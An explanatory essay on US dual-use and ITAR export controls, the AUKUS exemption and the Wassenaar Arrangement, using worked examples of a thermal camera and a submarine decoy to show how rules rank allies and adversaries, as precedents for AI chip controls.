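# Arms export controls that treat allies and adversaries differently, as precedents for AI

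## How an export rule decides who may receive what

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who abroad may receive them. Most exports, such as furniture, need no permission, but almost all weapons sales need a government's approval. For thousands of other products, including machine tools and thermal cameras, the rules depend on the buyer. A company in Toronto can order a thermal camera from an American maker and have it within the week. A company in Abu Dhabi may have to wait while officials in Washington consider the sale, and a company in Tehran cannot lawfully buy the camera at all.

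Western governments have applied different export rules to allies and adversaries since the early Cold War. In 2025 and 2026 the US government used the same lists of countries to decide who could buy advanced AI chips, so the history of the older controls is directly relevant to how such rules are likely to work for AI.

### The four questions

Most cases involving a dual-use item, meaning a product, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, depend on the answers to four questions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the published body of US federal rules, words them as "What is it?", "Where is it going?", "Who will receive it?" and "What will they do with it?" An exporter considers these questions before shipping, and a licensing officer considers them again if the exporter has to apply for a license.

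Export rules classify an item by its place on a control list, the published list of items whose export needs permission. The entries are technical and often very specific, such as lasers above a certain power or cameras above a certain speed. The American dual-use list is the Commerce Control List, and each entry on it has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Products not on the list, mostly low-technology and consumer goods, are labeled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

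The destination is the country where the item will end up, whatever ports it passes through. A primer for exporters from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2020) explains that the ECCN and the destination together settle every control that rests only on technical parameters and geography. The recipient and the use can add a licence requirement to a sale that would otherwise need none. BIS keeps lists of companies and people who may not receive American goods, or may receive some of them only under licence. A seller needs no licence to supply a dairy with a stainless-steel pump, but needs one for the same pump if it knows the pump will go into a chemical-weapons plant. BIS warns that even an EAR99 item may need a licence if the buyer or the purpose is of concern, or if the country is under embargo.

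### Two departments, three regimes

The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls licenses weapons and other items on the US Munitions List, while BIS licenses dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Cameras can fall under either system. The dual-use entry for cameras in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, refers exporters of certain models to Category XII of the Munitions List. Kansas State University's shipping guidance advises exporters who cannot tell which rules apply to ask the Directorate for a ruling. BIS also licenses the "600 series", which includes many lesser military items that used to be on the Munitions List.

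The State Department controls arms exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which carry out the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The ITAR are US law rather than an agreement among member countries. Exporters who violate them can face criminal penalties, and the rules still apply to American parts after they are built into other countries' products.

The Wassenaar Arrangement started work in 1996 with 33 states and now has 42, which agree by consensus on a munitions list and a dual-use list. The commitment is political, not legal, and its Secretariat stresses that each state alone decides whether to approve a sale.

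Seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and India joined as the 35th member in June 2016, according to BIS. The MTCR is also a political understanding rather than a treaty. Its members show the most restraint in exporting Category I items, the missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

Wassenaar and the MTCR are two of the four supplier clubs that write common control lists. The other two are the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which covers nuclear goods. All four are under strain. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by Bromley and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that states increasingly create new controls alone or through other frameworks. A plurilateral control is one that a group of like-minded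 states adopts in parallel, outside a regime that needs consensus.

### The basic terms

A licence is a government's permission for a particular export. For example, a lathe maker applies to BIS for permission to sell two machines to a Brazilian workshop. When a type of sale recurs and raises no concern, officials write a standing rule that lets anyone who meets its conditions ship without applying. Commerce calls this a licence exception, which BIS's *Part 740* defines as an authorization to export, "under stated conditions", items that would otherwise require a licence. State calls it an exemption. A manufacturer who sends a machine to a foreign trade fair and then brings it home can often use Commerce's exception for temporary exports. A recent State exemption covers much defence trade with Australia and the United Kingdom, America's partners in the AUKUS security pact.

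Officials review some license applications under a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless the applicant makes a strong case for approval. BIS applies that policy to items that would make a material contribution to Chinese weapons systems, but it applies a general policy of approval to a Chinese hospital that wants a controlled part for a scanner.

American export rules still apply to an item after it leaves the country, because a control that ended at the first foreign border would be easy to evade. If a dealer in Singapore buys an American oscilloscope and sells it on to Pakistan, the second sale is a re-export and may need its own American permission. If the oscilloscope ends up in a missile workshop that nobody approved, this is called diversion, which means that an item has reached an unauthorised user or place, or been put to an unauthorised use. Governments look for diversion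 through end-use monitoring, in which they check before or after delivery that the approved user has the item and is keeping to the agreed purpose. For example, an official might visit the dealer's warehouse and compare serial numbers. BIS also publishes an Unverified List of parties to past deals in which it could not confirm the end user, and exporters should treat a name on it as a red flag.

An export can take place without anything crossing a border. When an engineer in Ohio shows controlled design files to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, US law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export. Nationality therefore matters even in laboratories inside the exporting country.

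The last term is foreign availability, the extent to which a refused buyer can get a comparable item from another supplier. If the buyer can, the refusal loses a sale without keeping the buyer from getting such an item. BIS officers consider foreign availability when they review an application, and it can also lead BIS to change its rules. When BIS (2024) revised its licence requirements for certain cameras in March 2024, it gave as reasons the items' "global commercial availability" and the relationship with America's closest allies.

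### Rules about items and rules about recipients

An export rule is item-based if permission depends on what the item can do, whoever receives it, and recipient-based if permission depends on who receives the item, identified by country, nationality, ownership or organisation name. Few rules are purely one or the other. The American control on quantum computers is close to purely item-based. The Commerce Control List requires a licence for every destination if a machine has at least 34 working, connected qubits and a low enough error rate, though BIS allows a licence exception for some countries that have adopted matching controls. The American embargo on Iran is close to purely recipient-based, since it covers ordinary goods that appear on no control list.

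Most rules consider both the item and the buyer. The buyer's identity usually matters only once the item meets a technical threshold, and it then determines how strictly the export is controlled. In 2009 BIS dropped the list-based licence requirement for certain thermal cameras going to 36 destinations but kept it for cameras that a manufacturer would build into another product, so the rule depended on the camera, the country and the use. The 2024 revision eased controls for allies but also added an item-based control on very fast cameras. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Cameras Revised* gives the threshold as an exposure of a microsecond or less and a throughput of at least 13.43 gigapixels per second.

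An inspector can measure a frame rate on a bench, but a rule based only on frame rates treats a Canadian fire brigade and a hostile army alike. A rule based on recipients spares the fire brigade, but it requires the exporter to know who the buyer is and who the buyer might resell to.

### One camera, four buyers

Electricity companies use thermal cameras to find overheating transformers. Suppose one such company in each of four countries wants to buy the same model from an American manufacturer. The camera is uncooled, has a sensor of 640 by 480 elements, and runs at 30 frames a second.

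The manufacturer first classifies the camera, which falls under ECCN 6A003.b.4.b. The 6 stands for lasers and sensors, the A for equipment, and the zeros that follow for national security as the leading reason for control. The sensor has 307,200 elements, well over the 111,000 at which stricter treatment begins, so the entry lists three main reasons for controlling this model, each tied to a column: National Security Column 2, Regional Stability Column 1 and Anti-Terrorism Column 1.

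The exporter next checks the Commerce Country Chart, a grid in BIS's *Part 738* with a row for each country and a column for each reason for control. An X means that the exporter needs a licence, unless a licence exception applies. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* also sorts countries into groups. Group A holds partners: A:1 is the Wassenaar members except Malta, Russia and Ukraine, A:2 is the MTCR members except Russia, and A:5 is the tier with the widest access to one important licence exception. Group D holds countries of concern, by type of concern, and D:5 lists those under a US arms embargo, including China. Group E holds embargoed states and those that Washington considers supporters of terrorism. Israel has one mark in Group A and three in Group D, so the groups do not rank countries on a single scale from friend to adversary.

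The manufacturer can ship to Canada without a licence. The national security column exempts every country in A:1, including Canada, and for regional stability BIS requires a licence for all destinations except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

India also belongs to A:1, so national security is no obstacle to the sale, but regional stability is. The manufacturer can still ship the camera under a licence exception, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which is open to countries in A:5. Under eCFR's *§ 740.20 License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*, the manufacturer must tell the Indian company the camera's ECCN and get a signed statement before shipping. In the statement, the company promises not to pass the camera to a prohibited destination, use or user, and to give its records to the US government on request. No official approves the individual sale. After a bilateral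 understanding in November 2010, BIS removed India from three of the D groups and then exempted it from several columns of the Chart. Those exemptions did not fully cover thermal cameras, which are still listed as an exception in a footnote to India's row.

The United Arab Emirates has an X in both columns. Until July 2026 it was also in D:3 and D:4, the groups for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) records its move to A:5 on 10 July. Unlike other A:5 countries, it can receive goods under STA only if the consignee and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies and eight American technology companies with their subsidiaries. BIS mentions thermal imaging cameras as an example of the equipment these companies may now import for their data centres.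 Two Emirati AI firms, G42 and Core42, have approval for advanced chips but not for STA. The government's approval does not extend to state-owned corporations, so an Abu Dhabi electricity company that is not on the list needs a licence even if the state owns it. In the national security review, BIS officers will normally approve the licence unless they see a significant risk of diversion to a country in D:1, which includes China and Russia. They also consider whether the sale could upset the region's military balance.

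Iran's row in the Commerce Country Chart has no X's, only a reference to the embargo rules in part 746. The licence exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) cannot override those rules, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) barred every other licence exception for Iran unless part 746 named it. The Treasury Department also runs a comprehensive embargo on Iran.

| Electricity company in | What the Country Chart shows | Licence exception STA | Outcome |
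|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No licence needed | Not needed | The seller ships |
| India | Licence needed for regional stability | Open | The seller ships once the buyer has signed a statement |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence needed for national security and regional stability | Open only to approved organisations | An unlisted company needs a licence |
| Iran | Reference to the embargo rules | Closed | The embargo bars the sale |

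If the camera is slowed to 9 frames a second, entry 6A003.b.4.b no longer covers it. Older training slides from the US Department of Energy describe such models as licence-free for every country except those that Washington lists as supporters of terrorism, so the change removes the differences between Canada, India and the Emirates but not the restriction on Iran. The buyer can matter as much as the item. Under eCFR's *§ 744.9 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of certain cameras*, certain military users trigger a licence requirement in addition to any in the Chart.

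### Three tests

The camera example also shows how to judge a rule of this kind. One test is whether goods still reach the countries the rule is meant to keep them from. The Canadian company receives its camera with no questions asked, and a dishonest dealer in the same city could post another to Tehran. Whether the embargo keeps cameras out of Iran or only raises their price there depends on how often that happens and how often anyone notices.

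Export rules also burden companies in friendly countries. The Indian company has to sign a statement that its Canadian counterpart does not. A European firm that wants to put the American sensor in its own product may have to ask the US government where it can sell that product. Some firms avoid another country's re-export rules by building their products without that country's controlled parts, a practice called designing out.

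Governments that write an export rule, and anyone who defends it, should give the buyers it excludes a reason those buyers could recognise as more than favouritism. Wassenaar's members declare that their arrangement is "not directed against any state or group of states", yet BIS sorts buyers by country. The electricity company in Abu Dhabi has done nothing wrong, but it must apply for a licence to receive a camera that Microsoft's subsidiary in the same city can receive under a standing exception.

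## How US arms law ranks countries under ITAR

Under the dual-use rules, the maker of the thermal camera could ship to Canada without asking for permission. Under arms law, an American firm by default needs the State Department's permission to export anything on the US Munitions List, whoever the buyer is. State has lifted more of this requirement for friendly countries than for others. It refuses nearly all sales to the lowest-ranked countries and decides case by case for most of the world. Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom rank highest and can receive much of what they buy without a licence.

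### Proscribed countries

Section 126.1 of the ITAR has two tables of proscribed countries, to which the State Department's declared policy is to deny licences. One lists the countries under blanket denial. An Associated Press report, WOKV's *US removes Syria from arms export ban* (2026), names the seven that remained after Syria was removed on 1 October 2026: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Venezuela. The other table lists countries that are also under a policy of denial, but with exceptions specific to each country. A typical exception covers equipment for UN peacekeepers or non-lethal gear for humanitarian work. Russia is in this table, so having exceptions does not mean the US favours a country. The AP report omits this table when it describes the seven as the only countries still under a policy of denial. Caltech's *DDTC Country Policies and Embargoes*, a university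 guide that predates the latest removals, combines the two tables, listing Russia, Iraq and Zimbabwe alongside China and Iran.

Countries listed in § 126.1 face restrictions beyond the refusal of licences. The standing exemptions for routine exports, in eCFR's *Exemptions of general applicability*, do not apply to proscribed destinations. An exporter with a licence for another country may not use a ship or aircraft that a proscribed country owns or operates. BIS also bases Country Group D:5, the dual-use rules' list of arms-embargoed countries, on § 126.1, so a State Department decision about weapons can restrict trade in electronics.

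The grounds for adding a country are broad. They include UN Security Council sanctions and terrorism, according to the text reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from certain countries* (2014) also applied the policy of denial whenever an export would not be "in furtherance of world peace" and of American security and foreign policy, which gives the State Department wide discretion. The 2014 text named seven countries, and all but Eritrea and Syria are still under blanket denial. The Soviet Union and Vietnam were also once on the list.

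The State Department often revises its ITAR country list. In July 2025 it changed the entries for Haiti and six African countries to follow recent UN resolutions. In November 2025 it removed Cambodia, citing the country's "diligent pursuit of peace". CM Trade Law, a legal news site, reports that a further rule of 18 September 2026 clarified the denial provisions.

Syria's removal took several separate decisions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio rescinded its designation as a state sponsor of terrorism in August 2026. The law firm Steptoe warned clients in *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* that Syria was still on the § 126.1 list and in D:5. The State Department took it off the § 126.1 list some weeks later, but this only made its requests eligible for case-by-case review. Relief for Cyprus, a member of the European Union, has been more provisional. The department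 has suspended its proscribed status for a year at a time, and the suspension that began in October 2025 ran to 30 September 2026.

### Ordinary licences and notice to Congress

Most countries fall between the proscribed and the exempt. If a Brazilian shipyard wants an American naval radar, for example, the seller applies for a licence. If the seller will also teach the shipyard to build or repair the radar, the two sides need an agreement approved by the State Department. For classified items and what the ITAR call significant military equipment, the buyer generally signs a nontransfer and use certificate, form DSP-83, promising not to pass the item on.

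Before approving a large sale, State must also notify Congress and wait. The buyer's country determines both the size of sale that triggers notice and the length of the wait. For most countries, the general threshold is a $50 million contract and the wait is 30 days. For NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, the figures are $100 million and 15 days. vLex's *Implementation of Defense Trade Cooperation Treaties*, an older State Department proposal to write the more generous terms into the ITAR, added the condition that the higher threshold holds only if the transfer includes no other countries. When State drafted that proposal, the matching thresholds for major defence equipment, such as combat aircraft, were lower, at $14 million and $25 million.

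These thresholds also limit the closest allies' privileges, because the exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom does not cover exports that require notice to Congress.

### The Canadian exemption

Canada has the older of the two country exemptions, in § 126.5. An American exporter can send many unclassified defence articles without a licence to Canadian public authorities or to companies registered with the Canadian government. Under the text on the legal website LegalFix, an exporter needs a licence before sending an item to Canada if it knows that someone other than a qualified registered person will use the item, or that the item will go on to a country other than the United States, even as part of another product. FindLaw's *Canadian exemptions* notes that Canada can also use exemptions elsewhere in the ITAR, such as one for training in the basic operation of equipment it already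 has.

In 1999 the State Department cut back Canada's exemption after cases in which buyers had used Canada to pass American arms technology to third countries. It restored much of the exemption in 2001, by which time Canada had created its registration scheme. The exemption still mostly covers unclassified goods. Shephard's *Canada seeks to strengthen industrial ties with the US on classified programmes* reports that the Canadian government now wants to extend cooperation to more sensitive work.

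### Australia, the United Kingdom and the comparability condition

Congress created the newest exemption, § 126.7, through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, which added section 38(l) to the Arms Export Control Act. Before the State Department could exempt Australia or the United Kingdom, it had to certify that the country had export controls comparable to America's and had given American exporters a comparable exemption in return.

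The statute is fairly specific about what "comparable" means. The partner must require American approval before anyone re-exports American defence items to a third country. It must also obtain binding commitments from end users, keep something like a watchlist, share information with American law enforcement, and maintain a control list that covers everything the exemption covers. These requirements matter because once a weapon has gone to Australia without a licence, it is mainly up to Australian officials to keep it from buyers in proscribed countries, although American officials can still check on delivered weapons.

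It was unclear at first whether the exemption would be useful. Bialos (2023) argued in *Is the FY24 NDAA a missed opportunity for AUKUS technology sharing?* that the administration would have to act to produce exemptions that firms could use. Harris (2024) reported in *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* that the State Department updated Congress on its progress in April 2024 but did not certify either ally. State certified both that August. Its interim rule (State Department, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2024) took effect on 1 September 2024, and the final rule (State Department, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2025) followed on 30 December 2025.

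The exemption covers exports, re-exports, transfers within a country, temporary imports, defence services and brokering, but every party must qualify. American firms qualify by registering with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls and remaining eligible for licences. National government departments in the three countries qualify automatically. Everyone else in Australia and the United Kingdom, including state and local governments, must become an authorised user. A company applies and signs terms and conditions, and the governments vet it. § 126.7 therefore ranks organisations as well as countries, and an Australian firm that has not enrolled still needs a licence, just as a Brazilian firm does.

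The activity must also be "to or within the physical territory" of the three countries. Contractors complained that this kept them from supporting deployed Australian or British forces. State replied that Congress had set the territorial limit, but the final rule added a separate exemption for re-exports and transfers that support the three countries' armed forces on site.

A more basic dispute was over what Congress had exempted. Three commenters on the draft argued that section 38(l) lifts the "licensing or other approval requirements" for these transfers, and that State had no authority to add its own limits. State answered that Congress had removed only the duty to get permission beforehand. Registration, record-keeping, control over re-exports and the penalties for violations all remain. An American item in Britain therefore stays under American law for as long as it exists, as does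 a product that a British authorised user makes with technical data received under the exemption. Two other commenters wanted no exemption at all, arguing that it could lead to unsecured trade in munitions.

### What the closest allies still have to ask for

The exemption does not cover items on the Excluded Technology List, which is in a supplement to part 126. The list includes launchers for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, several kinds of classified countermeasure, and certain sonar equipment. It also includes manufacturing know-how and design methods for crewed submarines, even though the AUKUS pact exists in large part to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. One commenter warned that the submarine entry would disrupt the pact's main projects. State kept the entry, saying these technologies were critical enough to need continued review.

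State shortened the list of exclusions between its May 2024 proposal and the interim rule. It dropped one for source code and one for classified manufacturing know-how in electronics and sensors. It has promised to review the list every year for the first five years and from time to time after that, and to publish any change in the Federal Register. DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026) points out that the final rule brought no further relief. Australia and the United Kingdom keep their own lists of exclusions, and State expects that the three will never match perfectly because the national control lists differ.

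Missile technology stayed largely outside the exemption for two reasons. The Arms Export Control Act bars country exemptions from covering some rocket parts and the larger rockets and drones, on which members of the Missile Technology Control Regime promise restraint towards every buyer. State then excluded somewhat more than the statute requires. Commenters asked it to exclude only what the statute names, or only complete drones, and one pointed out that companies already interpret missile controls every day. State replied that a mistake has different consequences under an exemption. A licensing officer can catch a misclassified part on a licence application, but under an exemption the company decides for itself and the part leaves the country.

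That argument is good, and it applies to more than missiles. Any exemption lets exporters make a judgement that officials would otherwise make, so it suits items that exporters can classify reliably. State has narrowed the missile exclusion somewhat on those lines. In 2024 it removed flight control systems for drones, but a year later it declined to remove a group of articles that includes parts for missiles and space launchers. For anything on the excluded list, the allies apply for an ordinary licence, which State may refuse.

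### Nationality inside an approved company

Approval for a company does not automatically extend to everyone who works there. If an engineer in Melbourne with Australian and Lebanese citizenship opens an American technical drawing, the ITAR treat this as a release to both Australia and Lebanon, which is a proscribed country. The regulations call such a person a dual national. A third-country national is an employee who is a citizen only of some other country, such as a Malaysian working in Melbourne.

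Section 126.18 provides ways around this. Paragraph (d) lets a foreign company share unclassified items with employees whose only nationalities are those of NATO or EU members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. To use it, an employer has to ask staff which citizenships they hold and treat them differently according to their answers, which can be unlawful discrimination in several allied countries. Australian defence contractors, including Boeing's subsidiary, have had to ask state tribunals for permission to do this.

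The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* (2021) gives a company another option when it cannot implement paragraph (d) "because of applicable domestic laws". The company can rely on a security clearance from its own government, or it can screen employees for substantive contacts with proscribed countries, such as regular travel, business relationships or a continuing allegiance. Under this option, nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. This is better than sorting people by passport, but employees with family in a proscribed country, such as an engineer with parents in Tehran, will face questions that their colleagues will not.

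In 2024, State added paragraph (e) for classified items. It covers dual nationals of Australia or the United Kingdom who work for a national government department or an authorised user and hold an Australian, British or American clearance equivalent to the American SECRET level or above. State also listed paragraph (e) among the few exemptions that override the country prohibitions of § 126.1, so a clearance granted by an ally can allow someone to work with classified items even if that person is also a national of a proscribed country.

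### One decoy, from Rhode Island to Adelaide

Suppose a Rhode Island firm sells a company in Adelaide an unclassified acoustic decoy, which a submarine releases to lure a torpedo away.

The firm first classifies the decoy, which falls under Category XI(a)(2) of the Munitions List as an underwater countermeasure. The Excluded Technology List excludes classified articles in that paragraph but not acoustic decoys. The firm also checks the list's general entries, including one for anti-tamper features, which stop a buyer from opening a device to learn how it works. The State Department has said that this entry does not currently exclude products that already have these features installed.

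Next, the Rhode Island firm must confirm, at the time of shipment, that its own registration is current and that the Adelaide company is on State's online list of authorised users. One commenter asked the three governments to announce when they remove a company, but State answered that exporters are responsible for checking for changes. Any broker who arranged the deal must also qualify.

The firm then checks the value against the thresholds for notifying Congress. The State Department advises calculating the value of each shipment separately, so a long contract can qualify for the exemption even if its total is large. The firm states on the shipping documents that the decoy is subject to American export law, keeps its records, and ships. The buyer does not have to sign form DSP-83, and no official in Washington has reviewed the sale. The exemption also covers the Adelaide company's delivery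 of the decoy to the Australian Department of Defence.

Small changes to the facts can take the sale outside the exemption:

| What changes | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The product is a sonar array that detects and tracks submarines, or a part specially designed for one | Licence needed | The Excluded Technology List covers both |
| The Adelaide company wants to pass the decoy to a subcontractor in Perth that has not enrolled | Licence or another exemption needed | Every party must qualify |
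| One shipment exceeds the threshold for notice to Congress | Licence needed, with notice to Congress | The exemption stops at the threshold |
| The Adelaide company will manufacture the decoy from American designs | Approved agreement needed if the decoy is significant military equipment | The exemption does not cover manufacture of such equipment abroad |
| The Adelaide company wants to sell the decoy on to Japan | State's authorisation needed for the re-export | Japan is outside the permitted territory |
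| A contractor takes the decoy to an Australian submarine in Singapore | Possible without a licence | The support exemption applies if the contractor has a contract with the forces and is either embedded with them or working alongside and in support of them, and if the decoy first left America with approval |

Because the array is excluded, the exemption does not amount to free trade in naval equipment. A complete decoy can be exported without a licence, but a hydrophone specially designed for the array needs one. The manufacturing condition is also a significant limit, since joint production was one of the main reasons for wanting an exemption.

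### How far firms use it

By December 2025, more than 700 organisations in Australia and the United Kingdom had become authorised users. The State Department compared licence requests for the two countries with the Excluded Technology List over three months and found that the list would have ruled out about 18% of them. Officials processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, well within the statutory targets for Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada. Those targets are 30 days for applications related to government-to-government agreements and 45 days for others.

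The final rule gives neither the number nor the value of shipments made under the exemption, so these figures do not show how much trade now moves without a licence. A company can enrol and never receive a shipment. The 18% is a share of requests, and one request may cover a box of spare parts while another covers a missile programme. The other 82% could not necessarily have used the exemption, because a sale of items that are not on the excluded list can still fail the conditions on parties, territory or value.

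Firms seem to have taken up the exemption slowly. For more than a year after September 2024, State expedited every export licence application for the two countries, including those for goods that the exemption might have covered, while industry got used to the new system. One commenter described enrolment as burdensome, lengthy and inconsistent among the three governments, and another said that confusion over the British process had caused delays. State has since simplified the terms, and it now expedites only applications for exports that no exemption covers. Exporters may still apply for a licence when an exemption is available, and a cautious firm might well do so, since a firm that relies on an exemption must answer for its own reading of the rules without a government's written approval.

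### Speed, and what allies pay for it

The case for ranking countries is that licensing officers have limited time, which is better spent on a doubtful trading company than on a British shipyard. Faster approval also helps allies repair and build weapons together. Robertson (2024), in *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*, reported that two senior House Republicans thought the remaining restrictions could hinder competition with China. The Trump administration wants to go further. According to Brunnstrom (2026), in *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*, Assistant Secretary of State Fleet White said on 3 December 2026 that State hoped to move ahead with an ITAR general licence within "the next month or so". The licence would pre-approve transfers of some lower-risk items to close partners, including South Korea.

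Allies have complained about what certification requires of them. To obtain it, Australia passed the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024, which created several criminal offences, including supplying controlled military technology to a foreign national inside Australia without a permit. Citizens of listed friendly countries are excepted. Australia thus adopted its own version of the American deemed-export rule, and its universities and companies now have to apply a ranking of nationalities to their staff. McHerron (2026), in *Navigating export controls*, describes the result for Australian firms as a complex set of overlapping rules. Some European firms have instead designed their products to avoid ITAR parts.

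Requiring comparable controls serves a purpose, since an exemption is only as secure as the laws of the country that receives the goods. The complaint is stronger where the US keeps control after a partner has adopted such controls. One commenter suggested letting an Australian or British authority, instead of the US, approve the re-export of unclassified items to other close allies in support of AUKUS, but the State Department declined. So although Australia has brought its law close to America's, it still needs US approval to send an American decoy from Adelaide to Canada.

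Canada's position suggests that a country's place depends on more than trust. A commenter asked State to bring Canada into the new framework, and State replied that Congress had not included Canada in the law. White compared the planned general licence with an early stage of the arrangement for Britain and Australia. If State grants South Korea a general licence without asking it to rewrite its export law, Australians will have reason to ask why they had to rewrite theirs.

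## The Wassenaar Arrangement: a shared list without a shared list of enemies

Under ITAR, one government ranks all the others, whereas the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement control the same goods without having agreed on which countries to deny them to. CoCom, the Cold War committee that preceded it, had depended on a common enemy, which its members no longer had by 1993.

### CoCom and its end

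The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, operated from 1950 to 1994. Its 17 members were Australia, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products to withhold from the Soviet Union and other communist states. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, CoCom had no treaty or charter, and its staff of about 30 worked in an annex of the US embassy in Paris.

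Under CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, a member that wanted to sell a listed lathe to the Soviet Union needed the committee's approval, and any other member could veto the sale. Firms could still cheat, as Toshiba and Kongsberg did when they supplied machine tools to a Soviet shipyard, but no government could openly approve such a sale over an ally's objection without breaking the agreement. Members also restricted some adversaries less than others. In the 1980s they eased the rules for China, which they saw as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

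The end of the Cold War removed the basis for CoCom's embargo. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to work on removing obstacles to Russia's access to the world market in high technology, a goal that was hard to reconcile with an embargo. That November, CoCom's members decided to close it because, according to the official history in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), an East-West focus was "no longer the appropriate basis" for export controls. CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, though its members went on applying its lists at home until they had a replacement. *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the Europeans hoped the replacement would shrink the controls, while the Americans hoped it would preserve them.

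Russia joined the talks in September 1995, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. The new arrangement was supposed to prevent destabilising build-ups of weapons anywhere in the world, which would have been very hard without Russia, one of the largest arms exporters. The first plenary, in April 1996, broke off without consensus. It resumed in July with Bulgaria and Ukraine also taking part, and the founders approved the basic text, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996).

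The founders included Russia, so they could not have named the old target, and they did not name a new one. But they promised to cooperate to keep arms and sensitive dual-use items from a state's military users if its behaviour became "a cause for serious concern". The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, notes that the members have never agreed on which states meet that description, or on what makes a transfer destabilising.

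### Lists, refusals and notices

Members promise to control everything on two lists, which they review regularly and change by consensus. The Munitions List has 22 categories of military goods. The dual-use list has a basic tier and a Sensitive tier, which includes a small group of Very Sensitive items such as stealth materials and advanced radar.

Each government makes its own licensing decisions, but the tier determines how much it has to tell the other members about exports to non-members:

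| Tier of the dual-use list | Refusals | Approvals or transfers | Approval of a sale that another member refused in the past three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Totals, twice a year | No report | No report |
| Sensitive | Each refusal, within 60 days | Totals, twice a year | Notice within 60 days |
| Very Sensitive | Each refusal, within 60 days | Totals, twice a year | Notice within 60 days |

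For Very Sensitive items, members also promise "extreme vigilance", but each applies its own national criteria. Every six months, members exchange figures on weapons deliveries in eight categories, from battle tanks to small arms, which they added in 2003 after years of debate. All these exchanges are confidential. The Arms Control Association reports that a few members at first refused to take full part in the dual-use exchanges, but that participation has since improved.

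National officials can rank countries when they apply the common list. The United States closed most licence exceptions for Very Sensitive items but kept limited ones for the European Union, Japan and Canada, according to an archived American guide, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*. BIS also distinguishes between members by leaving Russia out of Country Group A:1.

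### One radar, two answers

Suppose the Egyptian coastguard orders an advanced radar in the Very Sensitive group from a Norwegian manufacturer. Norwegian officials refuse the licence because they fear that the Egyptian navy will take over the radar. They notify the other members within 60 days, and the rules entitle Russia to that notice as much as they entitle Canada.

A year later the coastguard asks a South Korean company for an essentially identical radar. Officials in Seoul know of Norway's refusal, but the Arrangement does not oblige them to follow it. They may judge that the coastguard needs the radar to catch smugglers and that the navy already has better ones. If they approve the sale, they must tell the other members within 60 days. Norway can complain through diplomatic channels, but it cannot veto the sale or appeal.

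Both governments have kept to the rules. If the radar had been on the basic tier, Norway would have reported its refusal only as part of a half-yearly total, and South Korea would not have had to tell the other members that it was undercutting one of them. If the buyer had been Turkey, which is a member, neither government would have had to notify the others.

When one member gives notice that it has refused a sale, a government that has to explain itself to its allies may hesitate to make the same sale. But every other supplier also learns from the notice that a customer is still looking.

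### Russia's veto

The Arrangement decides by consensus, so any member can veto new list entries, rule changes and applications to join. This became a serious problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because most of the other members were now trying to keep technology from a fellow member.

Outsiders cannot count the vetoes because the discussions are secret. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) relied on reports that Russia was hampering new controls in Wassenaar, the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In its review of 2025, SIPRI says that a Russian veto blocked several proposed additions to the Wassenaar list.

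Wassenaar's members still update the control list, and the blockage is mostly in newer technology such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking, where Western governments most want common controls. In 2022 the members added controls on supersonic flight and submarine propulsion. In 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they updated the entries for lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment, and dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), a trade-press article, describes progress at Wassenaar as "effectively stalled" since 2022, which is too strong for the list as a whole.

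Membership is formally open to any state that meets the criteria, "on a global and non-discriminatory basis", but one member's hostility is enough to keep an applicant out. Montenegro, a NATO member, began its application about ten years ago. According to a Montenegrin government document reported in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), the country has met every condition and Russia has been obstructing new members for some time. The European Commission has found that one participating country, which it did not name, is also blocking Albania. The newest member is India, which the others agreed to admit in December 2017.

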